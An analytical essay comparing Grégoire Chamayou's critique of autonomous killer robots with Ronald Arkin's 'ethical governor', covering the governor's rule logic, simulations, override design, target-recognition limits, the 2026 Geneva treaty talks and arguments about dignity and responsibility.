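# Grégoire Chamayou on autonomous killer robots and Ronald Arkin's ethical governor

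## Chamayou, Arkin and the move from remote control to autonomy

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Opponents call such weapons killer robots. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin and the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou disagree sharply about them. Arkin believes that robots could one day follow the laws of war, the international rules on conduct in armed conflict, better than human soldiers do. To that end he has designed software called the "ethical governor", which would check each proposed attack against coded rules and block any that break them. Chamayou thinks that the promise of an ethical robot mainly helps to get killer robots accepted.

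Chamayou makes his case in the last chapter of *Théorie du drone* (Paris: La Fabrique, 2013). Janet Lloyd's English translation appeared in 2015 as *A Theory of the Drone* in the United States and *Drone Theory* in Britain. Most of the book is about a different weapon, the remote-controlled drone, which is an uncrewed aircraft whose weapons a human operator fires from a distance. When Chamayou was writing, American forces had more than 6,000 drones of all kinds, and their armed drone patrols had grown by 1,200 percent between 2005 and 2011. To explain the drone's purpose, he cites David Deptula, an Air Force officer, who said that it lets a state project power without projecting vulnerability. Chamayou takes this to mean that only one side can now be hurt, and that combat becomes a campaign of slaughter.

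Chamayou takes his method from the philosopher Simone Weil, who advised in the 1930s that anyone studying war should look less at the ends people pursue than at what follows from the means they use. He summarizes the idea as "les moyens sont contraignants" (means constrain those who use them). Arkin recommends the robot for its purpose, which is to reduce civilian deaths, while Chamayou asks what follows from owning such a machine, whatever its owners want from it.

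The last of the book's five parts, "Corps politiques" (political bodies), deals with what drones do to the state and its citizens. Chamayou turns from drones to robots in its closing chapter, which is some two dozen pages long. The chapter is called "La fabrique des automates politiques", roughly "the making of political automata", though *fabrique* also means a factory.

### In, on and out of the loop

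The American military's official dictionary defines a drone as a land, sea or air vehicle under either remote or automatic control. *Théorie du drone* starts from that definition, and Chamayou adds that drones at the time combined the two. An aircraft can fly itself along a route while a person decides whether it fires. It is therefore useful to classify such weapons by the human's role in an attack. A human *in the loop* must approve each attack, a human *on the loop* can only supervise the weapon and stop it, and when the human is *out of the loop*, no one has any part in the individual attack.

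Keeping humans in the loop does not guarantee that civilians will be spared. Chamayou opens the book with the transcript of an American operation in Afghanistan in February 2010. For more than three hours, a Predator crew at Creech air base in Nevada followed three vehicles, working with a mission coordinator, a safety observer and a team of video analysts. A ground force commander had to give the final approval. When the analysts reported a child beside one vehicle, the drone's sensor operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the analysts were quick to see children but slow to see guns. The pilot later told the helicopter crews who were to fire first that about 21 men of fighting age were in front of them. Some twenty minutes after the helicopters opened fire, the crew in Nevada made out women and children.

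Chamayou gives two examples of the move beyond remote control. The first is the Pentagon's roadmap for unmanned systems for 2011 to 2036, in which officials planned to reduce human control and decision-making in stages, moving first to "supervised autonomy", which puts the human on the loop, and in the long run to full autonomy, which takes the human out of it. The second is the SGR-1, a stationary robot that South Korea placed in the demilitarised zone on its border with the North. It detects a person with cameras, motion detectors and heat sensors, takes aim, and fires a gun or an automatic grenade launcher if a remote operator gives permission.

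Because of that last condition, the SGR-1, as Chamayou describes it, has a human in the loop and is not an autonomous weapon. He calls it a precursor, which seems fair, since the machine already finds the person and aims, and the operator only has to give permission. Chamayou was arguing about where armies were heading. In 2013 he had only a plan and a precursor to point to, and he acknowledged that armies did not yet have operational "robots létaux autonomes".

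### Adorno and the flying bombs

To explain who is doing the travelling, Chamayou draws on the German philosopher Theodor Adorno, who was writing *Minima Moralia* in 1944 while Germany was launching V-1 and V-2 missiles at London. The missiles had no pilot or radio control, and engineers set them to come down after a certain distance.

Adorno first treats the missiles as a picture of the age. Hegel, who saw history as the work of reason, said after watching Napoleon ride by that he had seen the world spirit on horseback. Adorno replies that he too has seen the world spirit, with wings and without a head, and that this refutes Hegel. He likens the robot bombs to fascism because they fly with no one aboard and combine technical perfection with complete blindness. Taken alone, this comparison would imply that violence no longer has a human author.

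A few lines later he says something close to the opposite, and this is the passage that matters to Chamayou. Killing of this kind, he says, has turned into administration, and the enemy is no more than a patient or a corpse. Yet it takes more initiative than old-fashioned war did, because people have to put all their energy into creating a situation in which nobody seems to be acting.

Chamayou concludes from this, as his opening thesis, that it is a political mistake to believe that automation is itself automatic. When officials turn orders into programs and replace the people who carried them out with machines, power becomes hard to locate but does not disappear. He suggests looking for the people who hold it wherever someone is working hard to make them forgettable. That work makes an act of violence look like the mere functioning of a system, with administrators who fix faults, install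 updates and control access.

Chamayou is criticising the habit of talking about robots as if they were inevitable. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1980 that every step towards remote presence would in the long run be a step towards robots, and the defence analyst Peter W. Singer has written that technical and budgetary barriers can only delay our adjustment to a future that is coming anyway. Chamayou objects that the history of drones in the twentieth century is largely one of abandoned projects. This is a good reply to Singer, but a limited one, because projects that died for lack of money or working parts do not show that a government would give up a weapon that works. Adorno's remark shows that automating is a decision for which someone is answerable, but not that the decision can be undone.

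### Arkin's case

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), begins with exactly the sort of sentence Chamayou distrusts: "warfare will continue and autonomous robots will ultimately be deployed in its conduct." Arkin, who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Georgia Tech, calls on Clausewitz, Kant, Einstein and Freud as witnesses that people will go on fighting. He mostly leaves aside why wars start. His subject is how soldiers behave once they are in one, and whether a machine could behave better. He gives six reasons for thinking that it could:

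1. A robot need not protect itself. Where a soldier unsure of a target may shoot first in self-defence, a commander can let a robot wait, or sacrifice it.
2. Engineers will give robots better battlefield sensors than human eyes and ears, including radar that sees through walls, and acoustic and seismic detectors.
3. Designers can leave out the emotions that cloud judgment, such as fear, anger and frustration.
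4. Robots need not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin counts it among the probable causes of the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
5. Robots can combine more information from more sources, and faster, before they use lethal force.
6. A robot working alongside soldiers could watch everyone's conduct and report violations, and its presence alone might prevent some.

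Not all of these reasons support autonomy. A remote-controlled drone also has no one aboard to protect, and its operator can use the same sensors. A robot can watch and report without being armed. Only speed and freedom from human psychology favor autonomous weapons in particular. The 2010 transcript somewhat supports Arkin on human psychology. The crew in Nevada were in no danger, had hours to look, and still explained away the signs of children. Arkin cites press reports from May 2010 that blamed drone operators for Afghan civilian deaths, very probably in this same attack. Both men find that people operating at a distance protect civilians poorly. Arkin concludes that someone should restrain the technology itself.

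His main evidence about soldiers is a survey that the US Army Surgeon General's Office published in November 2006, covering soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq. About 10 percent reported that they had mistreated noncombatants, which here meant hitting or kicking them, or damaging or destroying Iraqi property, without necessity. Well over a third thought that torture should be permissible, whether to save a comrade or to get important information. Seventeen percent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Just under 10 percent said that their unit modified the rules of engagement, a military's own orders on when its troops may or must use force, in order to accomplish the mission. On other questions the two services differed:

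| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging or destroying private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite training | 28% | 31% |

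Respondents with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants, and losing a team member was also associated with more violations. The survey therefore supports the claim that a machine without anger would lack one cause of abuse.

The survey gives less support to the rest of Arkin's argument. Its data are self-reported, and several of the most alarming figures record opinions, not acts. The mistreatment that soldiers admitted to was beating and vandalism, whereas the robot's proposed job is choosing whom to kill. Above all, the survey measures only soldiers against the standard they ought to meet. Arkin claims that a machine would come closer to that standard, which no survey of soldiers can establish. His own list of the causes of war crimes is also awkward for his argument, because it includes unclear orders, weak leadership and pressure for a high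 body count as well as revenge, frustration and immaturity. Using robots would remove the desire for revenge, but they would still take orders from the same commanders.

Some of his other evidence points away from his conclusion. He cites the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who reported that only 15 percent of 400 men interviewed after fighting in the Second World War had fired at enemy positions, although 80 percent had had the chance. Historians have since disputed that figure, but if it is roughly right, it shows that soldiers killed less than their commanders wanted, which is not a humanitarian objection to human soldiers.

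Arkin expects robots to behave more ethically than soldiers can, but not perfectly. He calls his first steps very preliminary and says it is too early to tell whether they will succeed. He lists "daunting problems" that remain, including turning the laws of war into something a machine can reason with, telling combatants from noncombatants, and making clear who is responsible for sending out a lethal machine. He also hopes no one will ever need such robots.

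Arkin's case opens with a forecast that autonomous weapons are coming, but it does not depend entirely on that forecast. Even if governments could decline to build the weapons, as Chamayou insists they can, Arkin could still argue that they ought to build them, because soldiers without robots will go on committing crimes. But the forecast lets him avoid comparing a world with the robots to a world without them. If they are coming regardless, the only question is whether they will behave well or badly.

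### Where things stand in late 2026

The weapons have advanced since 2013, though it is hard to say how far. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have been used in some conflict zones, but not widely. The report does not name a specific model or battle. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots refers more loosely to autonomous technology on the battlefield, "including AI in the targeting cycle", a phrase that would also cover software that proposes targets for a human to approve.

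Governments have been discussing rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 framework treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed twenty-five days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol for autonomous weapons, according to Magnus Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian diplomat, then suggested a slower timetable ending in 2028, Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

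The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 governments in favour of a binding agreement. But the convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the drafts through the last night, as a "framework protocol" became a "protocol" and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three both were gone. The member states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus,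 an instrument" and gave themselves two more years to do it. Its rules could be binding or optional, as NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explained. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributed the weakening to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

Delegates of particular governments removed the word "negotiate" from that text at a particular hour, and no technical necessity made them do it. This is roughly what Chamayou means when he denies that automation is automatic. Arkin's forecast still stands after Geneva, however, because governments with the means to build these weapons remained free to do so.

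Officials judged the result more favourably than campaigners did. In a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), the Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a "significant step forward". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement but acknowledged that it could be viewed less favourably. Løvold points out that Russia and the United States can each veto any binding text, and advises governments that want a treaty to pursue it elsewhere.

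## How the ethical governor decides whether a robot may fire

Arkin built a working version of the governor in 2009 with two colleagues at Georgia Tech, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan. The governor is named after the device James Watt put on his steam engines to keep them running within safe limits. A separate control program proposes each attack, and the governor sits between that program and the weapons and forces "a second opinion" before the robot fires.

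In a later paper, *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner put the aim in symbols. Slightly simplified, their notation uses ρ for the response that the control program proposes and U for the set of all unethical lethal responses. The robot must never carry out a response in U. If the control program proposes one, the governor replaces it with an acceptable alternative or with the null response ∅, which means holding fire. The hard part is working out which attacks belong to U.

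### From sensor data to permission

The governor works on statements that are either true or false, so other software must first describe the robot's surroundings in such statements. In the design, the perception system gives each object a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty λ. Mission planners set a threshold τ for each class. If λ is below τ, the robot may not fire, though it can manoeuvre for a better look. Otherwise, the prototype records only that the target "is discriminated", and from then on it treats a target that barely passed the same as one identified with near certainty.

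Each time the control program proposes an attack, the software works out further statements from the mission map, outside intelligence and the proposed attack itself. These might include that the target is near a hospital, or that it is inside a kill zone, an area where the mission's orders allow attacks.

The governor then applies its constraints, the coded rules that either prohibit firing or oblige the robot to fire. At the core of each is a logical formula. The one that protects cultural sites is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", and if both halves are true, the robot may not fire. Prohibitions from the laws of war sit in long-term memory, because they rarely change. The rules of engagement for the current mission sit in short-term memory. An attack has to pass five tests:

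1. A human has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for the mission, and attacking serves some military necessity.
2. The target has cleared the recognition threshold.
3. Every active prohibition is false. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot reclassifies the person as a noncombatant and tells friendly forces to take a prisoner.
4. At least one active obligation to fire is true.
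5. A search finds a weapon and a release point that keep the expected harm within the permitted limit.

The robot fires only if A ∧ D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ H, where A is the first test, D is recognition, F₁ to Fₘ are the prohibitions, O₁ to Oₙ are the obligations and H is the harm test. Any true prohibition stops the attack, while the fourth test requires only one true obligation.

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that a lawful attack passes this fourth test only if the mission's orders also require it. A robot that comes across a lawful target nobody has told it to attack therefore leaves it alone. But if the orders require an attack and nothing in the code forbids it, the robot has no discretion to hold its fire.

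### How much harm the governor permits

In the fifth test, the governor tries to limit "carnage", the code's term for an estimate that combines damage to buildings with civilian, enemy and friendly casualties. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It goes through every release point from which that weapon would work, discards those that break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least carnage. If that is still too much, it moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If it runs out of weapons, the robot does not fire.

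"Too much" depends on military necessity, a number from 1 to 5 for how much destroying the target matters to the mission:

| Military necessity | No civilian harm | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
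| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Arkin's team called these values purely hypothetical, and someone would have to supply real ones before any army could use the table. Levels 3 and 4 are identical. The table sets no limit at level 5, so only the prohibitions protect civilians when the target is most important. The table does not give the number of deaths at which "low" becomes "medium".

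Arkin and his colleagues say they follow the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who holds that soldiers must try to reduce civilian deaths as far as possible, not just avoid intending them. But the published program tries weapons in order and stops at the first one that passes. It finds the least harmful way to use that weapon, without checking whether a smaller one would kill fewer people.

### The cemetery and the convoy

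The team tested the governor in MissionLab, Georgia Tech's simulator for robot missions. A simulated drone flew a fixed route over two kill zones, with orders to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks. It carried four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. For the test, the control program proposed attacking every enemy it recognised, so that the governor would have attacks to block.

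In the first scenario, the drone identifies enemy fighters attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone, and the control program proposes an attack. The programmers had classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition on attacking near such sites applies. The governor blocks the attack without consulting the harm table and reports the reason to the human commander.

The scene comes from a September 2006 Associated Press report headlined "Military Declined to Bomb Group of Taliban at Funeral", so the governor matched a decision that human officers had already made. It did so only because of where the funeral was held. If the fighters had held the same funeral in an open field inside the kill zone, none of the prohibitions that the team lists for the demonstration would have stopped the attack.

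In the second, harder scenario, an enemy convoy is close to a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy itself, and the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" applies, so the governor searches for a point from which to release the bomb, a GBU-12. It rejects points from which the bomb would damage the hospital, because the laws of war forbid that. It also rejects points from which the bomb would damage the apartment building, because the mission's necessity allows only limited civilian harm. It finds a point that spares both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi, and it permits the drone to drop the bomb.

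The team made up the weapon figures behind this result:

| Weapon | Chance of destroying a small convoy | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

On these numbers, the drone carried missiles that endanger civilians within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb. The program did not try them because the bomb had already passed. A commander might still prefer the bomb, since even if the drone fired all four missiles, each with an independent 20 percent chance of destroying the convoy, the convoy would survive about two times in five. But in the prototype, the order of the search determines this choice between military effect and civilian lives.

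The team is also inconsistent about how important the convoy was. It first gives the mission a necessity of 2 and calls that relatively low, but when describing the convoy attack it calls the necessity "moderate", which would more naturally mean 3. If the deaths in the taxi count as low harm, the attack is allowed at either level. At 3, however, medium harm would also be allowed, so it is less clear why the apartment building was off limits. Lowering the necessity from 2 to 1 could have saved the people in the taxi, because the governor would have rejected the bomb, since no release point spared everyone, and gone on to the missiles.

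Arkin and colleagues later added a component called the ethical adaptor for cases where the harm estimate proves wrong. After each attack, the robot compares the damage it finds with the damage it predicted and raises a number they call guilt, though they say the robot feels nothing. Guilt rises by a(β − θ), where β measures the harm done, θ is a threshold for that robot, and a is a scaling factor that can be lower for more important missions. As guilt builds up, the robot loses its weapons class by class, starting with the most destructive, and cannot regain them during the mission. In one simulation, a robot helicopter bombed a target expecting no civilian casualties, ground forces reported two dead, and its guilt rose. The weapon restrictions might prevent a second mistake of the same kind, though the operators can override them.

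### Recognising the target

These simulations show that the program applies its rules in the intended order. They provide little evidence of how it would perform on a real battlefield, because the simulator supplied the governor with a description of what was there. Arkin's team called accurate recognition of targets "a major assumption", and Arkin and colleagues later conceded that it was "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expected robots to overcome the problem eventually through the advantages in sensing and computing that Arkin claims for them. Until then, the governor can apply every rule correctly to a false description and approve the killing of a civilian.

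The Australian philosopher Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, thinks better sensors would not be enough. Better computer vision may let a robot tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella. But a man with a rifle is not necessarily a combatant, since in many war zones men carry weapons as a matter of honour. A tank may be decommissioned and standing in a playground. An unconscious soldier may look just like one lying in ambush. People sort out such cases from context, often political context, and Sparrow doubts that a computer could do so without human-level general intelligence. The governor has a branch for enemies who have surrendered or are wounded, but the published algorithm assumes that the robot can recognise them.

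Proportionality raises the same difficulty. According to Sparrow, how many civilian deaths an attack can justify depends on what destroying the target would achieve, whether another chance will come, and what other means are available. The prototype reduces all of this to one number from 1 to 5. Sparrow also objects that ethics is a matter of what actions mean, which no list of rules can capture. That seems a weaker objection to Arkin, who set out to make robots obey the laws of war and did not promise a machine with a full moral sense. But applying those laws also requires judgment. Sparrow was writing in 2016, and his doubts about what computers can infer from context are the part of his case that later progress in AI is most likely to overturn.

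To make the robot's task easier, Arkin (2015) proposed limiting autonomous weapons to specialised missions in which "bounded morality" applies, meaning that the robot has to meet moral standards only in the situations its designers planned for. His examples were clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone. He also wanted such weapons used only in intense wars between states, not in counterinsurgencies, where they would encounter more civilians.

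Sparrow accepts much of this. Few civilians travel by submarine, and tanks, warships and artillery usually differ from civilian vehicles in shape and heat signature. He concludes that it "simply looks false" to say robots could never reliably tell military from civilian objects in such settings. But he would not trust them against insurgents or infantry in cities, and clearing rooms often involves that kind of fighting. Arkin's restriction also rules out the kind of war used in his own demonstration of the governor, since the fighters in the cemetery were modelled on the Taliban.

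Recent evidence suggests that even the easier targets can be hard to recognize. Automatic target recognition in the 1980s and 1990s was sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026). The Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) describes how Russian forces have painted trucks with zebra stripes to confuse current image-recognition models, whose training images may not have included striped trucks. Training images are also scarce, which Berndt, Christensen and Jochumsen attribute to military secrecy and the cost of collecting pictures. They generate artificial images of vehicles to fill the gap.

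Arkin should worry about software that mistakes something harmless for a target. Failing to recognise a truck only loses the attacker a target, which is not a humanitarian objection. The recognition threshold would catch false targets only if the software reported low confidence when it saw something unfamiliar, and a model can report high confidence and be wrong. A US Army test shows how training can build in such a mistake. Soldiers taught a model to find tanks by showing it "hulks", old vehicles on a firing range, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments*. That is a sensible way to test on a range, but a model that learns to label wrecks as tanks could make the mistake in Sparrow's playground example.

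### Removing or overriding the governor

Chamayou would object to the governor even if it worked. Defenders of military robots say they will build the law into the weapon, as a manufacturer might fit every car with a speed limiter instead of leaving the police to fine drivers. Chamayou calls this claim an abuse of language. Engineers can write some rules into some programs, but anyone who controls the machine can uninstall or rewrite them. He compares the ethical software that comes with a robot tank to a free key ring that comes with a car.

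Arkin's own description of the governor supports Chamayou. Arkin's team called it a "bolt-on" component and presented this as an advantage, because engineers could add it to many kinds of robot without redesigning them. They could also remove it. Without the governor, the robot in the simulations would have attacked every enemy it recognised, even in cemeteries. Arkin's team said that the control program of a robot meant for real use would probably have its own ethical limits, but those would also be software.

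Arkin and colleagues thought about overrides in some detail. The governor sets a variable called permission-to-fire, and a human override reverses whatever it has set:

| Governor's decision | Human override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | The robot holds fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | The robot can fire against the governor's decision |
| Fire | No | The robot fires |
| Fire | Yes | The robot holds fire |

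One operator can stop an attack at once. Forcing an attack that the governor has forbidden takes two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, who must each send a separate coded authorisation. They must first read and acknowledge every rule they are about to break, and the system then notifies military lawyers and international authorities. The idea of allowing this override comes from Walzer, who lets leaders break the laws of war only in the face of imminent catastrophe. But Arkin and his colleagues are uneasy about the override and suggest that it "may be wise to omit it entirely from the design", in which case the robot could err only by not firing.

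These safeguards would make it harder for one angry or careless officer to misuse the robot, and to that extent they answer Chamayou. They do much less to constrain a government, which employs both key-holders and owns the code. Changing the laws of war stored in long-term memory also requires two keys, but the same government would hold both. If the governor is missing, Arkin and colleagues ask that the system still warn the operator of violations, but it can do so only if the people who removed the governor left the warnings in place.

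Still, Chamayou's objection proves less than he suggests. Governments can also rewrite a soldier's training or ignore a treaty, and few people conclude that training and treaties are useless. A speed limiter that some drivers remove still slows down the rest. The objection does show that the governor would not make war crimes impossible, because the weapon's owner would have to choose to keep it.

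In 2015 Arkin returned to overrides, proposing that humans be able to intervene while the robot is operating, to keep "meaningful human control". Sparrow points out that this would remove two of the robot's main military advantages, its speed and its ability to fight without a radio link. Humans also cannot rely on the robot to ask for help in difficult cases, because recognising that a case is morally difficult takes the same judgment as deciding it.

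### The Trojan horse

Chamayou also argues, on political grounds, that the promise of ethical robots gets a public that largely rejects killer robots to accept the hardware. The dangerous machine is certain to come first, and the software meant to make it ethical is optional and may never arrive. He calls this a Trojan horse. In his view, Arkin and his allies present automation as inevitable and offer to restrain its excesses while helping to bring it about.

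Chamayou lists Arkin's funders as evidence of their interest. They include the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the US Army, the Office of Naval Research, Samsung and Honda. The Army Research Office paid directly for the work on the governor. This shows that the military wanted the research, but not that Arkin's argument is wrong or that he does not believe it. An army would fund this project whether it wanted fewer civilian deaths or better publicity.

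Arkin's position in 2015 also fits badly with the picture of a salesman, since someone who only wanted to get the hardware accepted would be unlikely to ask governments to hold it back until the ethical part worked. Arkin supported a moratorium on developing and deploying autonomous weapons until researchers could establish whether they would reduce civilian casualties. He said he was not averse to a ban if they would not. He opposed a ban in advance, which he thought would ignore a moral duty to use technology against the atrocities and mistakes of human soldiers.

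But the argument for ethical robots can be a Trojan horse even if the people making it are honest, because a government can accept it, buy the robots and neglect the ethics. A moratorium would prevent that only while it lasted. Arkin's plan for afterwards is a "careful, graded introduction" of the weapons, which includes no way to make their owners keep the governor switched on. He also wanted a vigorous research programme alongside the moratorium, although it is hard to see how researchers could find out whether such weapons protect civilians without partly developing them. And he warned his fellow researchers that any useful work they do will sooner or later end up in a weapon or some other military system, so they should take responsibility for military uses of AI. The warning applies equally to his own work on autonomy, which an army could use without the governor.

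## Who kills and who is responsible when a robot fires

Even if the governor worked and its owners left it switched on, Chamayou would still have two legal objections to the robot. He considers both insurmountable, and neither depends on how many civilians the robot kills. The first is that giving a machine the right to kill people denies human dignity. The second is that the laws of war have no place for a weapon that is also a combatant.

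Chamayou reaches both through the word "humanity", which can mean what human beings are or a norm of conduct, as when someone asks a guard to treat prisoners with humanity. French has one adjective, *humain*, for "human" and "humane", so Arkin's hope that robots will be more humane than humans sounds like a contradiction in French. Chamayou explains that it isn't one, because people can behave inhumanely, which is why humanists urge them to live up to the name "human". Humanists still keep the two senses together, since their norm is an ideal for human beings. Arkin separates the two senses. If humane conduct means following the right rules, a machine could be better at it than people are.

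Chamayou has almost no complaint so far, and few people would object to a robot that carried the wounded gently to hospital. He objects when the humane act is a killing. Arkin's supporters must then hold that it does not matter if machines decide to kill people, as long as they do it humanely, which here means lawfully. Chamayou responds with a third sense of the word, humankind, and argues that the law could ban such weapons to protect it.

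Chamayou also argues more bluntly, about remote-controlled drones, that no machine for killing can be humane. Vilmer, who defends drones, replies that some weapons are more humane than others and that international law bans certain weapons for that reason, according to the summary in Geographical Imaginations' *Ideology of the drone*. This answers Chamayou's blunter claim well, but it doesn't address the two legal objections, which would apply even to a robot that never hit a civilian.

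### A machine with the right to kill

Chamayou states the dignity objection in a few lines. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. In war, combatants have a right to kill that other people lack.
2. An army that sends out an autonomous weapon gives that right to a machine.
3. If a machine can have the right to kill people, killing a person is no different in kind from destroying an object.
4. Treating the two alike denies human dignity, and the law may forbid it.

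He does little to defend the third step, and the governor's design contains evidence for and against it. The governor prohibits firing on enemies who have surrendered, a rule that makes sense only for people. But its carnage estimate counts people and buildings together.

Sparrow takes a better argument from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that whatever one person intentionally does to another, even in war, must be aimed at the other "as a subject". A soldier who kills an enemy still has to treat him as a person and recognise what makes him a lawful target. When a robot picks the target, nobody has that relationship with the person who dies, and in a sense nobody decides whether that person should live.

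This version works only if the robot is the killer. Sparrow doubts that it is, as long as robots are not moral agents, because we can equally well call the robot a tool with which a commander kills. The commander does not know who will die, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away, or someone who lays a mine. If those people can show their victims the respect that Nagel asks for, so can a commander who launches a robot. Chamayou's second step then fails too, because an army that uses a tool does not give the tool any rights.

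Sparrow points out, however, that the more people praise robots for making complex decisions alone, the harder it is to call them mere tools. Arkin and colleagues define an autonomous robot as one that "can make its own decisions", including decisions to kill, without direct human authorisation. They could reply that a robot "decides" only in the thin sense that a thermostat decides to turn on the heating. That fairly describes the governor, which works out whether a formula is true. The reply would be less convincing for a system whose makers could not reconstruct its choices.

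Sparrow therefore falls back on convention. Desecrating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. What counts as desecration varies between societies. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that are allowed to kill, and takes it to mean that most people think killing by robot treats human beings like vermin. He admits that this makes the case against the weapons weaker than their critics would like, but he thinks it is enough to justify a treaty.

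In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) expect the convention to change. People disliked supermarket self-checkouts at first and then got used to them. Nobody now thinks it disrespectful to kill with artillery, and Simpson and Müller see no reason in principle why robots should be different. They may be right about what people will come to accept, but public acceptance that comes from armies deploying killer robots is poor evidence that the robots were acceptable in the first place. Chamayou's complaint about the Trojan horse was that talk of ethics would wear down people's resistance to these robots.

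### Whether fewer civilian deaths would settle it

Arkin answers that robots would be worth having if they killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. Sparrow replies that this is the wrong standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. Even if civilians said they preferred robots, that would not justify using them, because the alternative might be badly trained, heavily armed nineteen-year-olds, and choosing between those two threats is not free consent. Sparrow is right that soldiers owe civilians more than a better-than-average record. But his standard gives little guidance to a commander who must send either soldiers or robots and knows that neither will be perfect.

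Simpson and Müller defend robots without relying on the total number of deaths. They ask how a policy distributes risk, using a population of 20 million people. The first two policies come from the philosopher James Lenman:

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Reduce everyone's risk equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
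| Protect most people at the expense of a few | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Reduce everyone's risk unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |

Protecting most people at the expense of a few saves nine more lives than the equal reduction, but a million people face five times their original risk so that others can be safer. Simpson and Müller think this is wrong. They compare robots to the unequal reduction, because the attacker's soldiers leave the battlefield and face no risk, while civilians on the other side face less risk than before, so nobody has grounds to complain. On this view, an army may use robots only if they endanger civilians less than an all-human force would, and as little as the technology allows.

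The argument depends on comparing robots with an all-human force. If a government goes to war only because robots make it easier, civilians who would otherwise have had peace are at greater risk. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that this is a serious objection and that they have not answered it. A government could also use remote-controlled drones, which keep its soldiers just as safe, so the robots would also have to be better for civilians than drones are.

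*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, by a philosopher at Loyola University New Orleans, uses dignity to argue for the robots in some cases. It imagines an officer in a just war who has to capture a position and can send either soldiers who will probably attack civilians or highly accurate robots. The paper argues that the officer may use the robots, even if doing so expresses contempt for the enemy's soldiers, because failing to protect civilians is a graver offence against dignity. If capturing the position would also prevent mass abuse of civilians, the paper argues that the officer must use them. The example assumes that the robots are accurate, which is disputed. It does show that someone who cares about dignity cannot reject the robots without considering what the soldiers would do, but Chamayou's objection would still count whenever the soldiers were equally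 careful.

### Weapon or combatant

For the other objection, Chamayou draws on Kanwar's *Post-human humanitarian law* (2011), a review of books about robotic warfare. The laws of war govern how people may use weapons, so they assume that a weapon is a thing and a combatant is a person who uses it. An autonomous weapon is a thing that uses itself, which makes it both weapon and combatant, and the law has no status for it. *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control* (Hughes, 2020) likewise describes autonomous weapons as both weapons and fighters, subject to rules meant for human beings.

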